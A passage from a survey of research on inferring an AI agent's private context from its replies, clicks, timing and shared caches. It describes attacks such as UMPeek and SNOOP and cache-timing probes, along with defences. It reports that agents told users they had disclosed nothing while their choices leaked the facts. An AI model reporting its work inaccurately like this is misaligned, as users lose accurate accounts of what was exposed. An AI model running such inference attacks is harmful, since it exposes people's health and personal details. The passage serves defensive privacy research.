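A model that follows the instruction more faithfully would then make its secret easier to infer. Suppose the secret is the digit 7, the model never writes it, and the attacker gets a list of 50 random digits. A fair source would leave out any particular digit in only about one in 200 lists, so a list with no 7 is very strong evidence that 7 is the secret. With a two-digit secret, a fair list of 50 numbers leaves out any particular value 61% of the time, and the attacker needs several hundred numbers before the missing value stands out. This helps explain why longer secrets are harder to recover.

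To test the first premise, the researchers computed

suppression = 1 − (how often the model writes the secret) / (how often chance would produce it).

A score of 1 means the model never writes the secret number, and 0 means it does so as often as chance would predict. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.63 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.69, while Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided the number almost completely. Ranking the eight models by suppression gave nearly the same order as ranking them by leakage, with a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. If the two were unrelated, a match this close would occur about one time in 900.

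That correlation mostly reflects the difference between models that leak and models that don't. It drops to 0.50 among the three leaky models that the researchers examined separately, but three models are too few for that figure to be informative. GPT-5.4 suppressed more than Opus but leaked less. The data therefore fit the claim that some suppression goes with some leakage, but they don't show that leakage rises steadily with suppression. Some other property of the leaky models, such as how closely they attend to the system prompt, might produce both suppression and leakage.

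A further experiment put other numbers in the context alongside the secret one. In the simplest version, the prompt labelled the secret as a secret code and included three other numbers of the same length. In the hardest version, the secret was one line in a user's memory file, surrounded by a biography full of numbers. The table shows how often the decoder recovered a two-digit secret on the four models that leaked in this test. The decoder had not seen the test secrets in training, and random guessing would be right 1% of the time.

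| Model | Labelled, few numbers | Labelled, clutter | Memory file, few numbers | Memory file, clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54% | 54% | 62% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 45% | 32% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38% | 35% | 23% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 26% | 29% | 14% | 0.3% |

The decoder named one of the other numbers no more often than chance. But it was trained to find the protected number, so it would be unlikely to name a different one even if that one also affected the replies. This result is therefore weak support for Fairoze and colleagues' conclusion that only the protected value leaks. Training a second decoder to find an unprotected number would be a fairer test. Their counts of what the models wrote are better evidence. Opus produced the protected number between 2 and 11 times less often than the unprotected ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never produced it.

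The last column matters most for personal agents, whose contexts are cluttered. On three of the four models, the leak almost disappeared. A much larger test with four-digit secrets still found some leakage on Opus, recovering about 0.3% of the secrets in the same cluttered file, 30 times the chance rate.

### Leakage without avoidance

An experiment on an open model suggests that suppression is at most part of the explanation. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) put a four-digit PIN into the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, told the model not to reveal it, and asked for ten random even numbers. The model's weights are public, so their attacker doesn't need a trained decoder. The attacker inserts each candidate PIN into a copy of the prompt, computes the probability of the observed list, and picks the PIN that makes the list most probable. The best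 possible attacker uses the same likelihood comparison, and here the probabilities are exact rather than estimated.

From one list, the researchers could tell which of four PINs was in the prompt, or that there was none, 77% of the time, against 20% by chance. They then discarded every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits or a number that differed from it in one digit, and accuracy stayed above 73%. From about 20 filtered lists, they recovered exactly 24 of 50 new PINs, each one of 10,000 possibilities. The same search recovered one of six PINs on Phi-3.5-Mini and none of six on OLMo-2-7B.

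About 2% of the unfiltered lists contained the PIN itself. Ten even numbers drawn at random would include a given even PIN 0.2% of the time and would never include an odd one, and three of the four PINs in that test were odd. Qwen3-8B thus seems to have written the secret more often than chance, although a familiar string such as 1234 might turn up anyway. Simple avoidance of the PIN does not explain what leaked.

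The effect of the instruction's wording also differs between the two studies. Fairoze and colleagues found that more forceful secrecy instructions increased leakage on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, as suppression predicts. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that accuracy on Qwen3-8B fell from 79% under the ordinary instruction to 50% when they told the model to act as if no password existed, and to 44% when they warned it of an audit for leaks. These findings need not conflict. Forbidding a model to reveal a value gives it something to avoid, while telling it to behave as if the value were absent asks for behavior that would prevent the leak. The models also differ greatly in size.

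Two results from Fairoze and colleagues are hard to explain by suppression alone. Deleting every digit from a reply removes the gap where the secret would have been, yet the length and meaning of the remaining text still identified the secret. Avoiding a digit might change the surrounding text, for instance if a model writes six tips instead of seven, but nobody has shown that this accounts for the results. Fairoze and colleagues also measured leakage from OLMo-3-32B-Think, an open model, at different stages of its training. An attacker starts with 6.64 bits of uncertainty about a two-digit number, since 2 to the power 6.64 is about 100. After the last stage, 1.37 bits remained, which fits the idea that training a model to follow instructions increases leakage. But only 2.91 bits remained for the base model, before any such training, so more than half the information was already leaking.

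A more general explanation is that a language model computes each token from its whole context, and nothing in that computation removes the influence of irrelevant facts. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Qwen3-8B's internal activations as the model began an unrelated list, and the classifier correctly predicted the first digit of the PIN 98% of the time. Suppression may be one way such a fact affects the output, and a strong one in models trained to keep secrets.

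Inferring records from their influence on output probabilities also requires answers that can vary. When Bhardwaj and colleagues asked for numbers between 1 and 10, Qwen3-8B wrote nearly the same list every time, and accuracy fell to chance. Similarly, if an assistant answered every meeting request with a fixed sentence and a time, Tom would have little to analyse beyond the time.

### Whether suppression explains the memory result

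Fairoze and colleagues state that their attack on numbers needs a designated secret, because a general instruction to be discreet "gives suppression no particular value to attach to" and so leaves the decoder nothing to decode. The memory experiment did not single out any memory as secret. Its system prompt came from Mireshghallah and colleagues, whose standard wording tells the model to consider the memories when it writes and contains no secrecy instruction. If the experiment used that wording, suppression in the defined sense cannot have produced the advantage of 0.319.

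The simplest alternative is that the model did what the prompt asked. A model told to consider a memory may let that memory affect a message's choice of events, formality or excuses. *BenchPreS* (2026), a test of whether models apply a user's stored preferences only where appropriate, found that even leading models struggle to do so in messages to third parties. Models that follow preferences more closely also over-apply them more. A trained classifier could pick up features such as tone and style, which a judge of stated facts would miss.

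Avoidance could still play some part, because developers train models to be tactful about health or money even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. If the model uses a memory, messages written with it should contain more material on related subjects than messages written without it, whereas avoidance should lead to less. The published figures don't show which happens. If Nadia's assistant is applying the record, keeping irrelevant records out of the context or telling the model to ignore them might help. If it is avoiding the record, a stern instruction to protect her health information could make Tom's task easier.

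### Cues that a recipient can read without training

A recipient may not need a classifier to infer which records were loaded. *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025) distinguishes explicit leakage, where a reply states the protected fact, from implicit leakage, where it gives enough clues for an outside reader to predict the fact with confidence. For example, a reply that mentions a prescription for sertraline and regular psychotherapy implies depression without naming it. The attacker in that paper steers the conversation over many turns to draw out such clues. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when the recipient only makes an ordinary request and reads the answer.

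The researchers built ten simulated users, each with 27 harmless memories, and added three records that pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as type 1 diabetes, pregnancy, a religion or financial distress. An assistant then answered routine requests about hotels, travel, meals or meetings. A separate model, GPT-5.6-Luna, saw only the reply and guessed private facts about the sender. The researchers counted only combinations in which the task could be completed without the sensitive records. They also repeated every case without those records, since a guesser might name diabetes by luck or because of a harmless memory.

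In one case, a coordinator asked a user named Paula whether she could attend a conference and whether the hotel should know anything. The assistant, running on GPT-6.1-Sol, requested a refrigerator "suitable for storing insulin". The guesser's first guess was diabetes. In the runs without the diabetes records, the guesser guessed only that she was vegetarian.

The leakage score is the share of cases in which the guesser names the attribute when the records are present, minus the share when they are absent. It has the same form as the advantage of a recipient who answers "loaded" whenever they guess the attribute. A case counts if any of five replies reveals the attribute. The table uses the guesser's first guess. "Stated" means a reply contained the attribute's name or a listed synonym. The cautious prompt told the assistant not to overshare sensitive information.

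| Model | Stated, standard prompt | Inferred, standard prompt | Stated, cautious prompt | Inferred, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

With the cautious prompt, four of the five models almost never named the attribute, but recipients could still infer it in 13% to 24% of cases on those four. The prompt had little effect on usefulness, lowering the share of replies that met all the task's requirements by no more than about two percentage points on any model.

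The boundary between "stated" and "inferred" favors the models because it counts as inference some requests that many people would call disclosure. A request to store insulin counts as inference only because "insulin" is not on the list of words for diabetes, and a request for a certified kosher meal does for the same reason. The scores also describe the worst of five replies, while a hotel coordinator usually receives one. The guesser had instructions to look for private facts, which most coordinators do not have.

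Even so, this attacker needs much less than the one in the memory experiment. They don't have to know which model wrote the reply, collect training data or have a candidate record in mind. If Nadia's assistant asked a restaurant for a low-salt meal before a team dinner, Tom could guess why from general knowledge.

Asking for discretion reduced leakage on all five models, but demanding secrecy more forcefully increased it in some of the number experiments. A recipient relies on the meaning of a reply, and a cautious model leaves out some of the cues to the records. A trained classifier might still detect the records from the reply's length or style when a recipient finds nothing, but Huang, Fu and colleagues did not test this.

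Removing the name of a condition from memory gave no reliable protection either. For GPT-6.1-Sol, the researchers rewrote the records so that, for example, a tax document listed glucose monitors and insulin but no longer mentioned diabetes. Under the cautious prompt, recipients inferred the attribute in 20.6% of cases, versus 21.0% with the original records. Bare statements such as "The person has type 1 diabetes" led to less leakage (14.0%), perhaps because they gave the assistant fewer practical details to act on. If an operator deleted the names of illnesses from Nadia's store, most of those details would remain.

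## Inferring loaded records from the agent's choices and actions

An agent's choices can reveal a private fact even if it sends no messages. Suppose Nadia asks her assistant to sign her up for her company's wellness newsletter, which has heart-health, back-care and general editions. The assistant picks heart health, and the firm that runs the newsletter can see the choice in its log.

The choice has at least three possible explanations. Nadia may have asked for that edition. The model may pick it for everybody, perhaps because it comes first on the page. Or record 2, the cardiology appointment, may have been in the context and changed the choice. Only the third would justify an inference about her records. Deciding among them is the attribution problem. A researcher can address it by rerunning the agent without the record, but the newsletter firm can't.

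### A leak in one session and a channel over many

Shahriar and colleagues define this kind of leakage with probabilities. Let S be the private fact that the agent picked up earlier in the session, with S = none if it picked up nothing. Let O be the action that the site's log records, and let V be everything else the operator can see, such as cookies and request headers. With the page and the task held fixed, a behavioural side channel exists if

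Pr(O = o | S = s, V = v) ≠ Pr(O = o | S = s′, V = v)

for some action o and some pair of values s and s′. If the assistant picks heart health more often after reading about a cardiologist than after reading about a dentist, the newsletter page is a side channel. Conditioning on V leaves out anything the operator could have learned without watching the choice.

They call a single session a "leak" if the agent picks the option that matches the fact it holds. A leak can happen without a channel, as when an assistant that picks heart health for everyone matches Nadia's record by luck. Its choice is equally probable whatever her record contains. An assistant that always picked an edition other than the matching one would never leak in this sense, but it would still have a channel, because an operator who understood its habit could rule editions out.

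### Separating the record from habit

Their benchmark, AgentTell, has 20 scenarios, each about one kind of fact, such as an occupation, a subscription plan or membership of an organisation. A session runs as follows:

1. The user instructs the agent, "Don't tell any website about my other accounts or my personal details."
2. The agent does a task on a first site, where it comes across the fact. For example, it looks up the user's job title in a staff directory.
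3. It goes to a second site for another task, such as finding resources for the user. The page links to resources for clinicians, developers and educators, and to general resources.
4. The second site's log records which link the agent opens.

Every link completes the second task, so the task does not require the agent to reveal the fact. The researchers also ran "cold" sessions, in which the agent received only the second task. They rotated each fact through all its possible values, and they shuffled the options in every session.

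Rotation, which compares loaded sessions with different job titles, controls for habit better than comparison with a cold session does. The loaded sessions share the same first task and differ in little except the title and its related details, whereas a cold session lacks the whole first task.

The study covers 9,760 sessions on six models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V and Kimi K2.6. Agents that had read a fact picked the matching option in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions. They picked a given option 1.2% of the time when the fact pointed to a different one. An agent that always chose the same position on the page would have picked the matching option in about 17.9% of sessions. Agents took the general option in 87.2% of cold sessions and 31.2% of loaded ones.

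For each model, Shahriar and colleagues subtract the cold rate of matching choices from the loaded rate. The difference is the advantage of an operator who infers that the agent had read a fact whenever it chooses the matching option. The average advantage ranges from 0.53 for Qwen to 0.66 for GPT-5.6, and 14 of the 20 scenarios showed a channel on all six models.

Even when the advantage is high, a click can be weak evidence if few visiting agents have read the relevant fact. Suppose one in ten has, and that the pooled rates are typical of a single page. Of 1,000 agents, about 61 would pick the option that matches what they had read. Up to 115 of the 900 others would also pick a specific option, because at most 12.8% of cold agents did so. In the worst case, then, only about a third of the specific choices would be based on a fact the agent had read. If half the agents had read one, that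 share would be about 83%.

### Agents that intended to keep the fact private

In 1,383 loaded sessions, the agent wrote in its notes before reaching the second site that it would not share what it had read. It then leaked the fact in 56.7% of them, compared with about 62% of the remaining sessions. In one case, Claude noted that it would not pass on the user's subscription plan and then opened the help guide for that plan. Agents seem to have treated only what they typed as disclosure.

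However, the agents could apply the privacy instruction when choosing what to click. In 840 sessions, the agent had written down the fact but still chose the general option, and in all but one of them it cited the instruction in its reasoning.

The user may never find out about the leak. In 34.5% of leaking sessions, the agent assured the user in its final message that it had disclosed no personal or account information. In one message, the agent wrote that it had "only used that information internally to pick the correct guide to open".

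More reasoning may not stop recipients from inferring sensitive facts. Huang, Fu and colleagues tested written replies and found that raising GPT-6.1-Sol's reasoning effort from low to high cut outright statements of sensitive facts from 18.1% to 4.9%. The share of cases in which recipients could infer the fact fell less, from 42.2% to 35.4%.

### Facts the earlier task needed

Some first tasks required the agent to use the fact, such as finding out whose membership list the user was on. Others only exposed the agent to it, such as working out next year's union dues from a page headed with the union's name. Thirteen scenarios had both kinds. The average leakage score, in percentage points above the cold rate, was 70.7 when the task required using the fact and 32.0 when it didn't.

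The agents' notes help explain the gap. Agents wrote the fact down in 93.3% of sessions when the task needed it and in 25.5% when it didn't. Once it was in the notes, they leaked it at similar rates, 81.3% and 84.8%. The software shows the agent its earlier notes at every step, and information from the first site reaches the second through those notes. A fact the agent never wrote down was therefore probably absent from its context when it chose. If so, the gap comes more from which facts stayed in the context than from how strongly a loaded fact influenced the choice.

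The kind of fact also seemed to matter. Scores averaged 83.0 across ten scenarios about personal attributes, account settings and items such as documents, but only 2.6 for the user's bank and 2.8 for their health provider. But 13 of the 15 first tasks about banks, health providers and consumer services did not need the provider's name, so the effect of the kind of fact is hard to separate from the effect of whether the task needed it. Membership of stigmatised services, such as a gambling site or a recovery programme, is better evidence of a real difference, because four of its five tasks needed the name and the score was still only 10.0.

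### Whether the request invited the choice

The controls account for habit better than for the effect of the request itself. Many of the second tasks asked for tailored results, such as the resources "most relevant" to the user or the route that "applies to them". On a natural reading, an agent that opens the clinicians' page for a nurse is doing what the user asked, and it has to notice that this conflicts with the privacy instruction.

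The request was worded the same whichever fact the agent held, so the wording can't explain why agents with a nurse's record opened the clinicians' page and agents with a teacher's record opened the educators' page. The request prompted the agents to tailor their choice, but which page they chose depended on the record. An operator reading the log can therefore use the choice to infer the record, even though the request prompted the tailoring. But the 61.1% figure may overstate leakage on errands that don't ask for tailoring, and running the same pages with neutral instructions would show by how much.

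In several scenarios, the general option was also false for the user. For example, to avoid revealing which document was the user's, the agent had to select an option stating that none of them were. These false options can't be the main cause of the leakage, because pages with a true general option leaked just as much, with average scores of 95.6 for subscription plans and 90.7 for occupations.

### Attribution from the outside

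Tom can't run a cold session, because he has never seen Nadia's assistant without her records. UMPeek, the attack that Li and colleagues designed, tries to solve the attribution problem from his position:

1. The attacker lists in advance the decisions that a type of task makes visible, such as diet, price or time of day.
2. They send an ordinary request that leaves some of these open. If the request itself fixes a value, they ignore that value in the reply.
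3. They turn each remaining choice into a hypothesis. If a request for restaurants doesn't mention diet and the agent recommends only vegetarian places, the user may be vegetarian.
4. They repeat the request to see whether the choice recurs.
5. They switch to another task that leaves the same matter open, such as ordering catering. A vegetarian menu supports the hypothesis, while a meat-heavy one contradicts it.
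6. They accept a claim only if a visible choice supports it and no comparable choice contradicts it. A claim that rests on an implicit choice also needs support from a second reply.

The attacker uses each reply to choose the next request, so that it tests hypotheses that are still undecided. If the attacker can't tell from the replies which of two explanations is right, it accepts neither.

Li and colleagues tested UMPeek on four collections of personalised tasks and three memory systems, with up to 16 follow-up requests. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of recovered claims that are correct with the share of true claims recovered. UMPeek scored 0.619 overall, and between 0.467 and 0.817 in the twelve combinations of task collection and memory system. The best of seven earlier attacks scored 0.100, but the comparison somewhat favours UMPeek because several of those attacks try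 to extract stored text, which an attacker cannot obtain in this setting.

A smaller balanced test shows where the information came from:

| Version of the attack | Recovered claims that were correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full UMPeek | 63% | 0.651 |
| Without the acceptance rule | 55% | 0.606 |
| Fixed sequence of follow-ups | 38% | 0.281 |
| No follow-ups | 33% | 0.153 |
| Text of the first reply only | 0.3% | 0.003 |

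The full attack and the fixed sequence both used about 15 follow-ups, so the gain came from choosing them well. The full attack was still wrong about more than a third of the claims it accepted, according to a rule that compares words and may reject some correct paraphrases.

Repeating and switching tasks help distinguish the record's influence from the request's, but they are less effective at ruling out the model's habits. Suppose Tom asks for a meeting, then a phone call, then a site visit, and the assistant proposes a morning each time. He concludes that Nadia prefers mornings, which is correct according to record 1. He would have seen the same replies and reached the same conclusion if the underlying model proposed mornings to everyone. UMPeek discards obviously generic suggestions, but an attacker who can't observe how the model behaves without the user's records can't reliably tell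 which suggestions are generic.

The cardiology appointment would be harder for Tom to recover. It affects one afternoon, so few other tasks would confirm it, and the assistant would avoid Thursday at 14:00 in much the same way for a dental appointment. UMPeek is better suited to lasting preferences, which affect many decisions.

### Commercial memory services

Li and colleagues also tested memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0. They loaded invented conversation histories into their own accounts, let each service decide what to keep, and chose 20 of the facts it kept. With three requests per fact, UMPeek's average F1 was 0.500, compared with 0.180 for the next best attack. Its lead was clear on Amazon's service and Mem0, but the margins of error overlapped on Google's service.

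In one test on Mem0, a request for lesser-known places in Iceland produced suggestions chosen for their photographic appeal. UMPeek correctly inferred from these suggestions that the user liked travel photography.

The researchers separately tested OpenClaw, a complete personal assistant. All 25 of the facts they targeted showed in the assistant's first reply, so an attacker would have needed no follow-ups. But the researchers had selected facts that the assistant was known to have kept, and it had kept only 28 of the 206 they checked. The results for all four systems therefore show how exposed a fact is once an agent has retained it, not how much of a user's history is exposed.

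### Defences against repeated requests

Two of the three defences in the study inspect each reply before the agent sends it. PrivacyChecker tests whether the information suits the setting, and the Theory-of-Mind defence assesses how the recipient might use it. The third, Stateful Counterfactual Exposure Control, compares the agent's choice with the one it would have made without personalisation. It adds up the differences over successive requests and withholds a choice once the total passes a threshold.

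The table gives UMPeek's average F1 across the four collections, followed by the agent's task score on each. Lower F1 and higher task scores are better. The task scores are on different scales, so they are comparable only within a column.

| Defence | Recovery | Multiple choice | Task dialogues | Tool use | Questions about past conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivacyChecker | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
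| Theory-of-Mind | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Counterfactual control | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

After 16 follow-ups, recovery was about 65% of the undefended level with PrivacyChecker and 90% with the Theory-of-Mind defence. A reply that looks harmless by itself can still rule out a competing explanation for an earlier reply. Counterfactual control did better because it compares the agent with and without its knowledge of the user, which Tom can't do. But it removed some of the personalisation that users want, and its task scores were the lowest in two of the four columns.

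Adding up the evidence over successive requests contributed almost nothing to the defence. In a smaller test, removing this step raised recovery only from 0.179 to 0.190, while removing the comparison raised it to 0.242. A cleverer attacker might also learn from the choices that the defence withholds, since a withheld choice suggests that the user's records would have changed it. These tests did not measure this possible weakness because UMPeek learns only from released choices.

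### Choices on the attacker's own website

An active attacker can design the agent's options as well as record its choice. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces SNOOP, a system that measures this risk for agents that research questions on the web. The attacker controls a website and places a link to it on a page that the agent reads. The site offers references on different topics, and the agent requests the one that suits its task. Each request narrows down what the user wants to know, even though the agent sends out no private text, and the next set of references divides the remaining possibilities more finely.

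The researchers tested four agents on three models, using 500 questions from the StackExchange forums and 378 turns of longer conversations. SNOOP's average F1 was 0.89 for recovering the concepts in the forum questions and 0.80 for recovering facts about the users in the conversations. These averages exclude runs in which the agent never produced a usable series of choices (6% for the forum questions and 17% for the conversations). The researchers also placed their links on pages that the agents had visited in trial runs, so a real attacker would probably get far fewer chances.

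SNOOP uses a language model to turn its observations into a question or profile, so the model might simply be guessing well. To check, Liang and colleagues replaced the agent's real choices with random ones. On one agent, with failed runs counted as zero, F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.10 for the forum questions and from 0.80 to 0.09 for the conversations. Given only the general subject area, the language model scored 0.13 and 0.12. The information therefore came from the choices, and a fixed habit could not have matched hundreds of different questions.

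SNOOP does not separate the user's request from the loaded record, because the request is part of what it is designed to recover. If Nadia's assistant chose a reference on heart disease, SNOOP would not reveal whether she had asked about the disease or the assistant had loaded her appointment.

Four existing defences, which scan for injected instructions or block private text from leaving, lowered F1 by at most 0.03. Liang and colleagues propose that the agent instead download every page a site links to and choose from the local copies. This cut F1 to 0.39 for both the forum questions and the user profiles, but required more than four times as many page downloads. The defence works for reading pages but not for submitting forms, because an assistant can't hide its choice by submitting every version.

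### Synthetic sites and fixed lists of options

Shahriar and colleagues built their own simple pages, and Liang and colleagues used a stored copy of real ones. In AgentTell, the second task followed the first immediately, so the results don't show how long a fact keeps affecting an agent's choices. Real pages also have prices, advertisements and options of unequal quality, which could hide a record's effect or give it more ways to show.

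In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) ran shopping agents on the live Amazon and eBay sites. The user's prompt mixed details needed for the purchase with irrelevant ones, such as a divorce. Over 1,080 runs, the agents revealed the irrelevant details through clicks, scrolling and filters about five times as often as through typed text. Removing those details beforehand raised the rate of successful purchases by up to 17.9%.

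The study by Roh and colleagues is good evidence that the behaviour occurs on real sites, but weaker evidence for attributing particular actions to private details. For the less direct cases, they relied on a language model that saw the private details while deciding whether an action revealed one, so it could connect a click to a divorce that a shop would never have guessed. Their count also doesn't subtract the clicks that an agent without the detail would have made anyway. The models, GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini, are well behind current ones.

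A fixed list of options makes the attacker's inference easier. AgentTell's pages offered at most eight specific options, one of which always matched the fact. In Liang and colleagues' tests, a single choice among four distinct topics identified the right one 93.8% of the time, but accuracy fell to 50% with 16 topics. With overlapping topics, it fell from 62% to 13%. Narrowing the options in stages helped, but after four stages the whole path was right only 49% of the time.

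UMPeek needs no list of possible values, but the attacker still decides beforehand which kinds of decision to watch. In each case the attacker can recover only distinctions that the task or page lets the agent express. If the newsletter had no heart-health edition, Nadia's assistant could have loaded the appointment and signed her up for the general edition, and her entry in the firm's log would have looked the same as anyone else's.

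## Inferring loaded records from timing, shared caches and network traffic

Two runs of Nadia's assistant can send the same words and click the same links but still differ in how they run. An extra record in the context adds processing time, though text the server processed recently takes less time. A different context can also change which parts of a model run, or which websites a research agent visits. Someone who measures these differences may learn about the context without reading any output.

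Loading one short record barely changes the response time. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, found that skipping the work on 1,024 tokens saved 68 to 69 milliseconds on one type of graphics processor (GPU), or about one millisecond per 15 tokens. Record 2, at roughly a dozen tokens, would add less than a millisecond, which ordinary network delays would hide. Long documents and reused text produce much larger timing differences.

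### Why reused text gets a faster answer

Before a model produces its first output token, it processes the whole context. For each token, it computes sets of numbers, called keys and values, that it uses when processing later tokens. The server stores them in a key-value cache. In chat models, a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the keys and values for the start of a prompt are the same whatever follows. If a later prompt begins with exactly the same text (the same prefix), the server can reuse them, which is called a cache hit. On a cache miss, it computes the keys and values for the whole prompt.

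Suppose a prompt consists of a 4,000-token document followed by a 200-token question, and the server processes 10 tokens per millisecond:

| Event | Document not in cache | Document in cache |
|---|---|---|
| Request arrives | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| Document ready | 400 ms | 0 ms |
| First token of the answer | 420 ms | 20 ms |

The last row is the time to first token. Queues and network transit add noise to both columns, but a gap this large would usually still be detectable.

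The match must be exact from the first token, and many services reuse a prefix only above a minimum length. Record 2 is far too short alone, but an agent's instructions and tool descriptions come before it and can make the prefix long enough. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) examined 17 public prefixes from three coding agents and counted between 1,559 and 8,794 tokens that an outsider could reproduce. They observed minimum lengths of 256 and 1,024 tokens.

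### Cache membership and the single probe

*Isonomy*, the other study by Sun and Xiao, measures attacks on cache membership, which is the fact that a cache holds a given prefix. The attacker tests for it with a probe, a timed request that begins with the guessed prefix. If hits and misses are equally likely, then

Pr(correct guess) ≤ (1 + ε) / 2,

where ε is the single-probe advantage, the same true-minus-false-positive measure as before. An ε of 0.98 allows the attacker to be right up to 99% of the time, and an ε of 0.07 up to 53.5%.

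The definition allows only one probe because the probe puts the guessed text into the cache. A second probe would hit even if no one else had used the text.

A cache hit on somebody else's text shows that a recent request's context began with that text. A miss is weaker evidence that nobody used it, because the probe may have reached a different server or the cache may have discarded the text, which providers keep for five minutes to 24 hours.

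### Caches at commercial providers

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) found caches shared between users on 7 of 17 services, as reported in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*. In September and October 2024, they sent prompts of 5,000 random letters from one account, then sent prompts with the same first 95% from another. Because the letters were random, nobody else could have sent the same prompts. They compared 250 response times from the second account with 250 for entirely new prompts. After the researchers reported their findings, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations.

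Gu and colleagues could not recover unknown prompts token by token. They couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token, and each wrong guess went into the cache and spoiled later measurements. Their results support a model in which the attacker already has a candidate text. That text must be long, because detection fell to chance as the matching prefix got shorter.

Sharing has since returned through intermediaries. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no sharing between accounts that connected directly. It then tested them through OpenRouter, which forwards its customers' requests to many providers under its own account. On Fireworks, probes from a second customer were clearly faster. On Groq, every reply that gave a count of cached tokens showed a match with the other customer's text. On OpenAI, 4.8% of probes showed a match, which is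 below the paper's detection threshold but hard to explain without some sharing, because the prompts were random. The paper found no sharing when each customer supplied their own provider key.

The Groq result relied on reported token counts rather than timing. Many providers report how many input tokens came from the cache, because those tokens cost less, and an attacker can read that number. In one of Fahey's direct tests, Groq's cache hits were slower than its misses on average, but the counts still identified the hits.

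Sun and colleagues found that the problem is common among such intermediaries. None of the five open-source gateways they ran gave each customer a separate provider credential by default. On OpenRouter, 12 of the 28 model listings they tested let one account read cache entries that another had created. Part of the cause is a shortage of separate caches. Anthropic, for example, allows an organisation 100 isolated workspaces, so an intermediary with more than 100 customers must have some share a workspace or separate them in another way. Sun and colleagues propose keeping the public opening of each prompt in a shared cache and separating customers after it, which would raise costs by 1.7% to 2.5% according to their modelling.

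### Detecting a hit through other requests

Sun and Xiao showed why a provider may fail to hide a hit by delaying the reply until it looks like a miss. Serving programs typically process requests in order and don't idle while work is waiting, so when a hit saves 68 milliseconds, every request queued behind it finishes 68 milliseconds sooner. An attacker can time those requests instead. *Isonomy* calls this the indirect channel, and the timing of the probe itself the direct channel.

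On one server running at up to half its capacity with realistic traffic, the indirect channel gave a single-probe advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. To cut the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server by adding random delays, the defender had to make the average delay 9 to 16 times the time saved.

Large commercial services seem to behave differently. In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao sent a request with either a very long new prompt or a 64-token one, and tried to tell which from the timing of other requests sent at about the same time. This should be easier than detecting a cache hit, because a long new prompt adds more work than a hit saves. The table gives the estimated advantage.

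| Service | From the request itself | From another request sent just after it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.997 | −0.004 |
| OpenAI | 0.793 | −0.010 |
| Gemini | 0.992 | −0.010 |

The slightly negative figures are measurement noise. The advantage from the indirect channel would be at most 0.074 on the routes tested, allowing for that noise and assuming that a hit is no easier to detect than a long prompt. The test covered one model at each company, and it provides little evidence about a firm that runs its staff's assistants on a single server, where conditions are closer to those in the laboratory.

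### Hiding hits without giving up the cache

The simplest defence is to give every account, or even every request, a separate cache, but this wastes computation. Isonomy keeps one shared cache and hides the hits. For each request that hits text from outside its own group, the system considers a "miss twin", the same request without access to that text:

1. It works out which server the twin would have gone to.
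2. It lets the real request use the cached text.
3. It holds the first token of the answer until the twin's would have been ready.

The reported token count and the bill are also based on the twin. Step 1 is necessary because busy services send a request to whichever server already holds its prefix, so a cache hit can change which queue the request joins. In one test, the upper estimate of the attacker's advantage was 0.433 without this step and 0.074 with it.

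The twin never runs, so its finishing time is unknown. One version of Isonomy predicts that time and adds a random delay. The other reserves the processing time the twin would have used and fills it with other customers' work where possible.

On eight servers, direct probes gave an estimated advantage of at most 0.07 against either version of Isonomy, and up to 0.98 without protection. For the longest prefixes, there were too few probes to rule out an advantage below roughly 0.2. In a test on two servers, the prediction version handled 98.4% as much work as unprotected sharing, compared with 94.5% for separate caches for each account. Users whose requests hit the cache don't get faster answers, so the savings go to the provider. Isonomy conceals only whether text was in the cache, and a longer context still takes longer for both the real request and its twin.

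### Retrieved passages that come after private text

Ordinary prefix reuse seldom works for retrieved documents. If Nadia's assistant and a colleague's assistant each put their own user's personal details before the same company policy, the prompts differ from the start, so the cached policy can't be reused. Newer software such as LMCache can reuse a passage wherever it appears, recomputing only part of it.

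In *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this reuse leaks information. They ran LMCache with two models of about 7 billion parameters on their own four GPUs. With a context of 16,000 tokens, the first token took 7,656 milliseconds on average when the cache held the document and 8,120 when it did not.

A single probe reveals less than this 464-millisecond gap suggests, because the times varied widely. The researchers report p = 0.025 from 30 measurements. If there were 30 measurements in each group, the times were normally distributed with equal variance, and the test was two-sided, a single probe would have an advantage of only about 0.23.

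The time also rose with length, by about 39 milliseconds for each full block of 256 tokens and about 0.13 milliseconds for each leftover token. Sun and colleagues use this pattern to estimate the length of a hidden context to within about 30 tokens. An estimate this precise could distinguish a context with a long medical letter from one without it, but would not detect record 2.

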